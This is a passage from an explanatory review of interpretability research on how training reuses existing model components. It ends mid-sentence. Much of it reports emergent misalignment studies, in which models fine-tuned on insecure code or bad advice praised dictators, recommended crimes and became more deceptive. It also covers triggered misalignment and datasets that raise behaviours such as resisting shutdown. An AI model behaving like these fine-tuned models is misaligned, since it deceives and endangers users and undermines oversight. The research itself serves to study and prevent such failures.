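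L = −(1/|U|) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over the positions t in U,

where U contains only the positions that an induction head could not predict by copying. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens.

The change greatly reduced copying. At step 5,000, a normally trained model with a billion weights continued random repeated sequences with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the altered model. A third model, for which the researchers excluded the same number of positions at random, scored 93.5%, so the loss of training signal alone does not explain the drop. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads scored above 80% at some point during training on a measure much like Yin and Steinhardt's induction score, while only one head in the altered model did.

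Function-vector heads still developed in the altered model, and they still mattered for learning from examples. Across 34 tasks where the answer has to come from the model's own knowledge, the altered model averaged 19.5% and the normal one 20.6%. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, the altered model scored higher, 22.1% against 15.1%. The two models acquired the ability to learn from examples at about the same point in training.

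The main comparison used one run of each kind, and both models did poorly on many tasks. However, two extra runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends. Heads seem able to pass through a copying stage before they encode tasks, but the later function doesn't seem to depend on most of them doing so. Someone who knew the training data might therefore predict that function-vector heads will appear, but still be wrong about which older heads they will come from.

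Şahin and colleagues also found a hint that the random starting weights predispose some heads to become copiers. Layer 4's output at step 5,000 of the normal run carries information about previous tokens. When they inserted this output into an untrained network, the highest copying-pattern score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that then scored highest also ranked among the top five at the end of training. This method needs activations from a partly trained model, so it isn't a forecast from the starting weights alone.

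### One strategy takes over another's parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a network small enough to analyze component by component, with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a third image for the network to label. The third image always belonged to the same class as one of the first two, and each class kept its label throughout training.

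The network could solve this in two ways. It could match the third image to the earlier one it resembled and copy the label beside it, which is in-context learning. Or it could recall from training which label the third image should have, look for that label in the sequence, and copy it. To tell these strategies apart, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the sequence. Matching then produces the swapped label, while recall produces the one from training. The network relied on matching at first, then used both strategies for a long period, and later switched to recall.

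The second-layer heads changed little during the switch. They attend to a label and copy it to the output, which both strategies require. The first-layer heads initially attended to the previous token, so each label carried information about the image before it, but they later attended to their own position. To test whether this change caused the switch, the researchers combined the final second layer with the first layer from each earlier checkpoint. Except for checkpoints from the very beginning of training, each combined network behaved like the checkpoint that supplied its first layer.

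So the second-layer heads kept their function while joining a new strategy, and the first-layer heads changed function. It is less clear whether the first-layer heads were repurposed, because gradient descent rewrote their weights and the experiments do not show that the old weights helped build the new function.

Sharing the second layer also made matching easier to learn. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels from one sequence to the next, so that only matching could work, a new network learned very slowly. It learned quickly when they gave it the final second layer from the ordinary run. Second layers from a network that had only ever been able to use recall also helped, but only if they were taken between roughly 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. A component may therefore be available for another use only during part of training, and examining the finished network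 will not reveal that it ever was.

The researchers captured this interaction in a small mathematical model, whose loss is

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖².

Gradient descent adjusts the vectors a, b, c and d towards their targets, marked with stars. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. The vector a represents the first layer's role in matching, d its role in recall, and b and c the shared second layer. The first bracket contains the matching error, and the factor after it is the recall error. The last term raises the loss when both a and d are kept. If μ is positive, only perfect recall can bring the loss to zero. But d has 160 entries and a has only 20, so recall takes longer to learn. In simulations, matching developed first and then gave way to recall, as it had in the real network.

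If matching could be as accurate as recall, μ would be zero, and the model also predicts that the faster strategy would then win permanently. Singh and colleagues made matching easier by including the exact image to be labelled among the earlier images. Matching then persisted in the small network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network. They had built the model to explain a switch they had already seen, but they also used it to choose a change to the data that altered the outcome as expected.

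### A direction that makes a model backtrack

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought and often backtrack, typically with a word such as "Wait" or "Hmm". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, investigated whether this behaviour uses something the base model already has. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been through distillation, which means fine-tuning on text written by a stronger model. Their procedure had four steps:

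1. They collected 300 chains of thought from the reasoning model, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked.
2. They ran the base model on the same text and recorded its activations at layer 10 of 32, between 8 and 13 tokens before each backtrack. This stretch usually includes the start of the preceding sentence.
3. They subtracted the average activation across the chains of thought in general, which left a direction associated with upcoming backtracking.
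4. They added this direction to the reasoning model's activations while it wrote new text, and counted how often it wrote "wait" or "hmm".

The calculation in the third step is a difference of means:

v = MeanAct(D₊) − MeanAct(D), where MeanAct(D) = (1/|D|) Σᵢ (1/|Sᵢ|) Σₛ A(pᵢ)[s].

A(pᵢ)[s] is the activation at position s in text i, and Sᵢ is the set of positions chosen from that text. D contains all the examples, and D₊ contains only those followed by backtracking. If the average activation were (2, 5) before backtracks and (1, 5) overall, v would be (1, 0).

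The direction from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack about as reliably as a direction computed from the reasoning model's own activations. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, whereas two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero. But neither direction made the base model backtrack, so fine-tuning must have changed how the rest of the network responds to this signal.

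Ward and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The direction doesn't directly raise the probability of words like "wait". It also had a much larger effect than directions computed from other parts of the reasoning, such as deductions or the initial setup of a problem. But random noise also increased the number of "Wait"s somewhat, so part of the effect may come from any disturbance to the model.

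This result comes from only one reasoning model, and counting "wait" and "hmm" is a rough measure of backtracking. The researchers found the count acceptable when they compared it with human and GPT-4o judgements, but a base model might reconsider an answer without using those words. The direction is also present in much of the text that isn't followed by backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

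The experiment shows that an old representation can drive a new behaviour, but nobody has established what the direction does in the base model. This matters because the paper's title calls the change repurposing, which implies an earlier function. The direction might represent that a line of argument is failing, which would help a model predict text by people who change their minds, but that is a guess.

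### Fine-tuning that strengthens an old function

Fine-tuning can also make a component better at what it already does. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, examined how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. Their prompts put objects in seven boxes, such as an apple in Box F and a computer in Box Q, and ended with "Box F contains the". The researchers used path patching to find a circuit of 72 heads that works as follows:

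1. Heads at the first mention of Box F collect information about where that part of the text is.
2. Heads at the second mention of Box F retrieve this information.
3. Other heads carry it to the end of the prompt.
4. A final group uses it to attend to "apple" and copies the word into the prediction.

The circuit passes along the object's position rather than its name. Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B, ablating all the other heads.

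| Model | Further training | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with users | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, using a small add-on to the weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, changing all the weights | 82% | 72% |

The arithmetic training data contained no boxes, but training on it raised accuracy on the box task by 16 percentage points. In Goat-7B, the old heads alone improved from 66% to 73%, a little less than half of the gain. Each group of heads also kept its role. Llama-7B became more accurate when the researchers transferred activations into it from the fine-tuned models' circuits, so the models still represented the information in compatible ways.

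In this case, the base model would have been a good but incomplete guide to which components the fine-tuned models would use. When Prakash and colleagues mapped the circuits in the arithmetic models from scratch, they found 175 heads, including roughly all of the original 72. The old circuit therefore did not include about 100 of the heads. The exact number is uncertain because path patching ranks heads by importance but gives no clear point at which to stop adding them. A list of heads also would not have revealed the bigger surprise, that arithmetic would help with boxes at all.

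### Knowing how and knowing when

Llama-7B could already track entities. It is less clear that base models can already produce long chains of reasoning, since they rarely do so unprompted. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of the difference between base and thinking models comes from using existing abilities at the right time.

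They first sorted sentences from a reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 types of step, using a very small sparse autoencoder. For each type, they trained a steering vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text while the reasoning model runs alongside it. When the two disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determine which steering vector to apply. The share of the performance gap that the hybrid recovers is

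(hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base).

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the largest model trained with rewards for correct answers scored 97.2%, its base model scored 69.5%, and the hybrid scored 95.5%. The hybrid therefore recovered about 94% of the gap between the other two. The following table shows average results across GSM8K and two harder problem sets.

| Size of model | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
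|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95% | |
| 1.5 billion | 81% | −2% |
| 7 or 8 billion | 62% | −3% |
| 14 billion | | 19% |
| 32 billion | 68% | 20% |

Venhoff and colleagues report averages of 76% for reinforcement learning and 11% for distillation. The 11% appears to include a model that received both kinds of training, since the models trained only by distillation average about 8%. The researchers' explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards a model's own attempts, and so favours steps it can already take, whereas distillation makes the model imitate a teacher that may use steps the model has never learned.

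The hybrid's performance depended on the directions of the steering vectors and on how the type of step was chosen. In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the three problem sets. Choosing the type of step at random reduced this to 20–28%. Replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model.

Even so, a high recovery rate does not mean that the base model could reason as well on its own if someone told it when to backtrack. The reasoning model chooses every intervention, and the researchers trained the vectors to reproduce that model's next tokens. A low rate is also ambiguous because, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, a better method of finding vectors might recover more.

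Ward and colleagues studied the 8-billion-weight distilled model in the table. It scored 94.3% on GSM8K, compared with 45.6% for its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 44.0% for the hybrid. This fits with the failure to make the base model backtrack. The base model contained a signal that could later trigger backtracking, but it apparently lacked the mechanisms to act on that signal usefully.

Developers know in advance which training method they will use, which is encouraging for forecasters. If these results hold up, studying the base model should be more informative before reinforcement learning than before distillation.

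### Reuse or reorganisation

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, argue in a July 2026 paper that reasoning training reorganises a model's internal dynamics globally. Instead of looking for individual components, they recorded the model's activations at the end of each sentence and compressed them into a short vector z. They assumed that the model is always in one of a few hidden states, and that its current state s determines how z changes:

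zₜ₊₁ = Aₛzₜ + bₛ + noise.

A matrix T gives the probability of moving from one state to every other state. Fitting this description to four base models and their reasoning versions produced the following averages, with the base model's figure first.

| Base model | Effective number of states | Probability of staying in a state | Transition structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
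| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

Transition structure measures how far the rows of T are from giving every state the same probability. Harrasse and colleagues emphasise it because it rose in all four pairs, but it depends on the other two columns. If a model stays in its current state with probability p, and no other state has a probability above 1/K, where K is the number of states, the distance for that row is exactly p − 1/K. For Llama's reasoning version, 0.82 − 1/4.65 is 0.60, and all eight figures in the last column are within 0.02 of the formula's result. The consistent increase therefore reflects greater persistence in Llama and a larger number of states in the two smaller Qwen models, and is little evidence of whether the models move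 between states in a more organised order.

Other results suggest that the hidden states reflect real structure in the reasoning. The states partly match recognisable stages of reasoning, and shuffling the sentences destroys the pattern. The differences between base and reasoning models also remain when only problems that both solve are compared. In one experiment that the researchers call causal, they shuffle the state labels in their statistical description, which then predicts activations less well. This result supports the description, but the experiment does not intervene in the network.

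In another experiment, the researchers did intervene, by nudging the base model's activations towards the transitions typical of the reasoning model. The base model then solved some hard problems that it had consistently failed. Its score on those problems could only go up, so the strength of this evidence depends on how much more these nudges help than random nudges of the same size.

Reorganisation in this sense is compatible with reuse, because a network could keep all its old components and still change the order in which it uses them or how long it stays with each. This is close to what Venhoff and colleagues mean by learning when. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct answers amplify structure already present in the base model. But this is hard to test on their models, because three of the four were trained by distillation and the fourth by a mixture of methods. Their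 description also does not locate the hidden states in particular components, so it cannot show whether a new state uses old heads and features or ones that fine-tuning built.

The disagreement is mainly about distilled models. Ward and colleagues emphasise what the reasoning version of Llama inherited from the base model, while Venhoff and colleagues emphasise what it had to learn. Both may be right, since a newly learned mechanism can take a signal from the base model as its input.

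### What the base model could have revealed

Suppose someone had inspected Llama 3.1 8B before its reasoning training and tried to predict the later role of the backtracking direction. Steering the base model along this direction would have produced no backtracking, so they would not have found even a faint sign of the future behaviour. The direction's activity would not have singled it out either, because it is present in so much text. It came to matter because training changed how the network responds to it, and that change had not happened yet.

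The forecaster would also have had trouble finding the direction, because Ward and colleagues computed it from the base model's activations on text that the reasoning model had written. They knew which behaviour to look for because fine-tuning had already produced it. The same difficulty applies to other components researchers might find in a base model, such as persona features or circuits left over from early training. Finding one shows that it is available, but not what later training will connect it to.

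Knowing the training data would help predict which components a model will reuse. In distillation, developers already have the teacher's text, so they could run the base model on it and compute directions for backtracking, deduction and other kinds of step. Before fine-tuning, they could record which directions they expect to steer the finished model, and how strongly. Ward and colleagues already have most of this method, but they applied it after fine-tuning. Making the predictions first, on several base models and with other directions for comparison, would show whether the method can identify the representations that training will use.

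## How narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour broadly

Reasoning training connected an old signal in Llama to backtracking, a behaviour that the developers wanted. Fine-tuning can also draw on an old feature in unwanted ways and change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of flawed examples, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

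### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and published it in 2025. They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes, although the data contained nothing of the kind. Emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with harmful requests. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that emergently misaligned models can still refuse such requests.

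As a control, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on secure code, and these models did not become misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes another control, in which nearly identical vulnerable code was presented as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so it apparently depended on what the answers implied about the assistant's intentions. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that those models were misaligned only when the trigger was present.

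The misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions but 6% on a set of 48 the team had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team chose the eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The 6% is therefore the better estimate of how often the model misbehaved on open-ended questions in general.

Researchers discovered this effect by accident. *Finding emergent misalignment* traces the discovery to an earlier project on whether models can describe their own behaviour. In that project, the team tested whether a model trained to write insecure code knows that it does so. The experiment failed, but the team later came back to it.

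Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising possible experimental results would be. The participants rated the actual results "highly surprising", especially the mention of Hitler and the anti-human statements. Owain Evans, a member of the team, says in an exchange quoted in *on emergent misalignment* that the participants did not know the results and did not expect them. This is good evidence that experts had not foreseen the effect, but the participants gave ratings rather than probabilities, so there is no forecast to score. The survey was also easier than real forecasting because it showed participants the possible results, whereas forecasters would have had to think of asking a coding model about dictators.

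### Features for bad characters

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI first showed that the effect does not depend on code. They generated wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers from any one subject caused broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on correct answers to the same questions did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on bad car advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

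To find out what had changed inside the model, they compared it before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million candidate features on GPT-4o's pretraining data.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They steered the original model with each feature and kept the ten that most strongly caused misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.
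4. They looked for the text that activates each of the ten.

The strongest of the ten features, which OpenAI calls the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's examples include a fictional villain planning a forced marriage and captured German airmen joking about their attacks on England. Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, such as long satirical passages of bad advice, and the remaining three relate to fiction or first-person narration.

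Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o's activations made it answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations almost eliminated misalignment in those trained on insecure code, but reduced it much less in those trained on bad legal advice. The change in the feature's activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Wang and colleagues selected the feature using many of the same models, which makes this separation less impressive.

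The researchers explain the broad change in terms of the training loss. During pretraining, the network learns to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Amplifying a character who gives dangerous advice makes the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, which lowers the loss on all of the examples at once. But the same character would also give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, such as robbing banks. Results from reinforcement learning provide some support for this explanation. When the researchers rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, it also became broadly misaligned, although a reward is a single number and conveys far less than a written answer. They suggest that the broad behaviour is easy to specify because the model already has a representation of it.

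Open models contain similar features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four such models before and after fine-tuning. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, and steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. In a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus, the text most associated with these features was about villains and domination.

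Fine-tuning also weakens the model's usual character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" feature whose activity fell more than any other feature's in the misaligned models. Restoring that activity by steering reduced misalignment to below 1%.

This is closer to reuse than to repurposing as defined earlier, because the toxic persona feature's triggers have changed more than its effect. In pretraining, the feature presumably helped the network predict what unpleasant characters would say next. After fine-tuning, it is active on users' ordinary questions but still pushes the output towards what such a character would say. Even its old function is only inferred from the text that activates it, and ablating the feature in the base model would be a stronger test.

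### How easily the change reverses

Very little retraining seemed to be enough to reverse the broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues retrained their GPT-4o model, which they had fine-tuned on insecure code, on secure code. After about 120 examples, misalignment was practically zero. Retraining on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misalignment. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice seems to have suppressed the broad behaviour without fully removing the narrow one.

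*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be careful about such results. In its experiments, a few good examples also appeared to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely because the responses differed in length. After matching the lengths, the researchers could move models in and out of misalignment repeatedly. OpenAI's result may have a different cause, but the speed of a recovery is weak evidence about what has changed inside the model unless the training sets match in superficial features such as length.

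### Was the feature there before fine-tuning?

The autoencoder results show which features are active in a misaligned model. Nadaf, an independent researcher, tested more directly whether the structure exists before fine-tuning. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, any difference in its activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. For each of four subjects, including code, he kept the four directions in the 5,120-dimensional activation space that captured most of this difference.

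The directions for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1. For random directions it would be 4/5,120, or about 0.0008. Nadaf saved the shared directions to disk before any fine-tuning and then intervened on them in two ways:

| Intervention | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning as usual | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the shared directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
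| Fine-tuning with random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, shared directions added at the highest dose that kept answers coherent | 45.4% |

This is stronger evidence than most studies of reuse provide, because Nadaf chose the directions before the new behaviour appeared. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and its score for giving bad advice in the trained subject fell from 0.902 to 0. The directions may therefore be necessary for giving bad advice at all, rather than for spreading it to other subjects. Removing them after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf also extracted the directions from a model already trained as an assistant, so the experiment cannot show that they formed during pretraining.

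Pretraining text influences how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes four models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on data that differed only in its text about AI. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%, and adding roughly 1% synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs reduced it to 9%. Documents about misbehaving AIs raised it to 51%, but made no difference on a second set of questions that the documents did not cover. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs kept its advantage after later training as an assistant. The scenarios test a model's predictions about AI in general, so they are indirect evidence about personas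 that narrow fine-tuning might amplify.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* argues that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to simulate characters, rather than giving it a bad character. The misaligned models' answers clustered near the top of the rating scale, quite unlike those of base models playing toxic characters. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that the persona direction has a causal role in Qwen2.5 models, but that its effect depends on the training method. Intervening on the direction can also backfire. Nadaf reports that misalignment rose from 24% to 51% when they steered a model away from it during fine-tuning. This was a single run, but it shows that locating a feature is not enough to predict what will happen when training works against it.

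### Harmless data with strange effects

Harmless fine-tuning data can change a model broadly. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on outdated names for birds, and the models began to behave as if it were the 19th century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists the bird names among six such datasets from that work. The datasets' other effects included a pro-Israel slant.

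The persona explanation also applies to the bird-name result. An old name is more probable if the writer is a Victorian, so amplifying a Victorian voice lowers the loss, and the model then uses that voice to answer questions about other subjects. The model could instead have learned only the list of names. Both solutions fit the data equally well, and a person reading the data would probably think of the narrow one.

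Ye and colleagues report a similar case in a commercial product, where Anthropic traced increased dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 to a dataset meant to teach business skills and used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

Ye and colleagues also built an automated search for datasets that look ordinary but have surprising side effects. It found 6,575 of them, typically with about 150 examples each, across eight target behaviours such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample predicted the side effects only slightly better than chance. The results show that such datasets are easy to produce, but not how often ordinary data has side effects, because the search selected for them. Some of the effects may also be fairly weak, since a dataset could qualify if the behaviour rose clearly above its previous rate and appeared in at least three test answers.

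### How common is emergent misalignment?

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, where it worked, and on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. The models then completed 240 open-ended sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and another model scored each completion's alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the insecure model scored than the secure one. Asterisks mark statistically significant gaps.

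| Model | Weights | Gap, first run | Gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | none | none |

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that only two of the 12 models are consistently susceptible. That count depends on requiring a significant gap in both runs. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base does not qualify, although its gap in the first run was larger than either of Qwen3-235B's. Five of the 12 were affected at least once.

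The choice of training data matters much more. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned on the same benchmark. Part of this increase may be the trained behaviour itself, since many of the test sentences concern safety and harm. But work at Imperial College London, described in Quanta Magazine (2025), also found that bad medical, financial and sports advice caused more misalignment than insecure code. Wang and colleagues saw this in GPT-4o too, and attribute it to how they generated the advice rather than to anything special about code. A study that uses advice will therefore tend to find the effect in far more models than one that uses code.

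Model size probably matters too, at least for code. Across the open models and GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and the gap, and only models with more than 200 billion weights were affected in both runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear relationship with size in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, but the largest had 70 billion weights, so the study could not have detected a threshold at 200 billion. The two studies agree reasonably well on insecure code, which produced an average rate of 0.00 across those eight models on Betley and colleagues' eight questions.

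In smaller models, the original control, which presents the same insecure code in an educational setting, can also produce misaligned answers. Nadaf's Qwen model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version. Some of what looks like emergent misalignment in small models may therefore be general damage from fine-tuning.

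Differences between models of similar size are harder to explain. Ministral-3-14B was by far the most susceptible of Domingues and colleagues' models, but it also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed. Domingues and colleagues suspect its unusual architecture is the reason, because their fine-tuning method adjusted the attention parts of only 16 of its 64 layers. A model's earlier training may matter too. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on one task can give later fine-tuning on another task broader effects.

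### Does stopping early prevent it?

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment results from overtraining. They saved checkpoints during the roughly 40 steps of fine-tuning and looked for the last one at which the insecure model was not significantly worse than the secure one. In the seven runs that showed an effect, the model had by then acquired on average 93% of its final skill at writing insecure code. For GPT-4o, whose checkpoints they could not access, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its default removed 76.5% of the gap and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

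The method did not work for medical advice, where misalignment appeared after about 39% of training and no run could avoid it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, offer a less optimistic account of early stopping. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice in the trained subject and in others. Across models and training settings, the two rates fell close to a line of the form

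Φ⁻¹(broad rate) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(narrow rate).

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself advice, the line accounted for 97% of the variation. Changing the training length or learning rate mostly moved a model along the line, reducing this spread by weakening the narrow behaviour.

These findings are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because the line becomes a curve when drawn in ordinary percentages. Suppose β is 0.8, close to some of the measured slopes, and α is −1.5. A narrow rate of 99% then goes with a broad rate of 64%, a narrow rate of 93% with 37%, and a narrow rate of 75% with 17%. The first six-point drop in the narrow rate lowers the broad rate by 27 points. Stopping training slightly early can therefore greatly reduce the broad behaviour even though the two behaviours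 remain linked. The line does not predict that the broad rate will reach zero, but Schreiber and Goldstein's test for safe checkpoints required only that there be no significant gap, so a small effect could remain.

The comparison is rough, because Mukherjee and colleagues did not test code, and a share of a model's final skill is not the same as a rate of bad answers. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also tried different learning schedules and found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss.

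Once a model had learned the narrow behaviour well, training only its late layers spread that behaviour less than training only its early layers. When Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the last three layers, the slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when they updated only the first three.

### The same rate, different behaviour

A single misalignment rate can also hide what has changed. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and left out test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data. For each behaviour they calculated

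Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it. A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, because it covers half the remaining distance to 100%.

These shifts, averaged over the eight behaviours, agreed well with the rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions (rank correlation 0.84), but the shifts on individual behaviours did not. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. The insecure-code models scored 0.00 on the eight questions but had shifted by 0.18 on discrimination. Two studies of the same model can therefore disagree about whether fine-tuning had an effect if they measure different behaviours.

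However, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once per dataset, so some of the differences between these profiles may come from chance in training rather than from the data or the model. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, three of the five affected models showed a significant effect in one run but not in the other.

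## Abilities that appear as models grow

A model can gain an ability that nobody trained it for without any fine-tuning. Larger models have some abilities, called emergent abilities, that smaller models trained in much the same way lack entirely. An emergent ability does not necessarily require new components. If tasks share components, as the circuits described earlier suggest, a model may already contain every part that a task needs and still fail almost every time, because the parts are not yet reliable enough to work in sequence.

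### Five steps that all have to succeed

Suppose that fixing a software bug takes five steps: finding the faulty line, working out the cause, writing a repair, testing it, and correcting anything the repair broke. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the model fixes the bug with probability

p × p × p × p × p = p⁵.

If a task has five steps and a model completes each one independently with probability p, it finishes the task with probability p⁵. This is 3% when p is 0.5 and 59% when p is 0.9, so the model becomes about 19 times as likely to finish even though each step becomes less than twice as reliable. Someone who tested only the whole task would see a new ability appear, when the model had in fact improved at five steps it could already do some of the time.

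Small tests make the change look even more abrupt. When p is 0.2, the model succeeds 0.03% of the time, so it will usually score zero on a 100-question test, the same score as a model that lacks the components entirely.

Real steps are rarely independent. If every step succeeds 90% of the time on the easy half of bugs and 10% of the time on the hard half, the average reliability of a step is still 0.5, but the model fixes about 30% of the bugs instead of 3%. A mistake in one step can also ruin the next, so p should be measured on cases where the earlier steps went well. A model that detects a failed step can retry it. One retry per step raises p from 0.5 to 0.75, and success on the whole task from 3% to 24%.

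The steps may also improve at different times. If four of them succeed 90% of the time and the fifth succeeds 2% of the time, the model completes 1.3% of tasks. Once the fifth step also reaches 90%, the model completes 59%. A forecaster who had tested each step separately would know to track the fifth, but only for a task that someone had already thought of and broken into steps.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

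*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Typically, models given a few worked examples in the prompt do no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and then do much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples among the abilities that seemed to emerge this way. Wei and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

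Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo challenged this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the loss on each token falls smoothly with the number of weights N, as (c/N)^α, where c and α are positive constants. Loss is −ln p, so the probability of getting one token right is exp(−(c/N)^α). If the answer has n tokens and the scorer accepts it only when all of them are right, the model's accuracy is roughly

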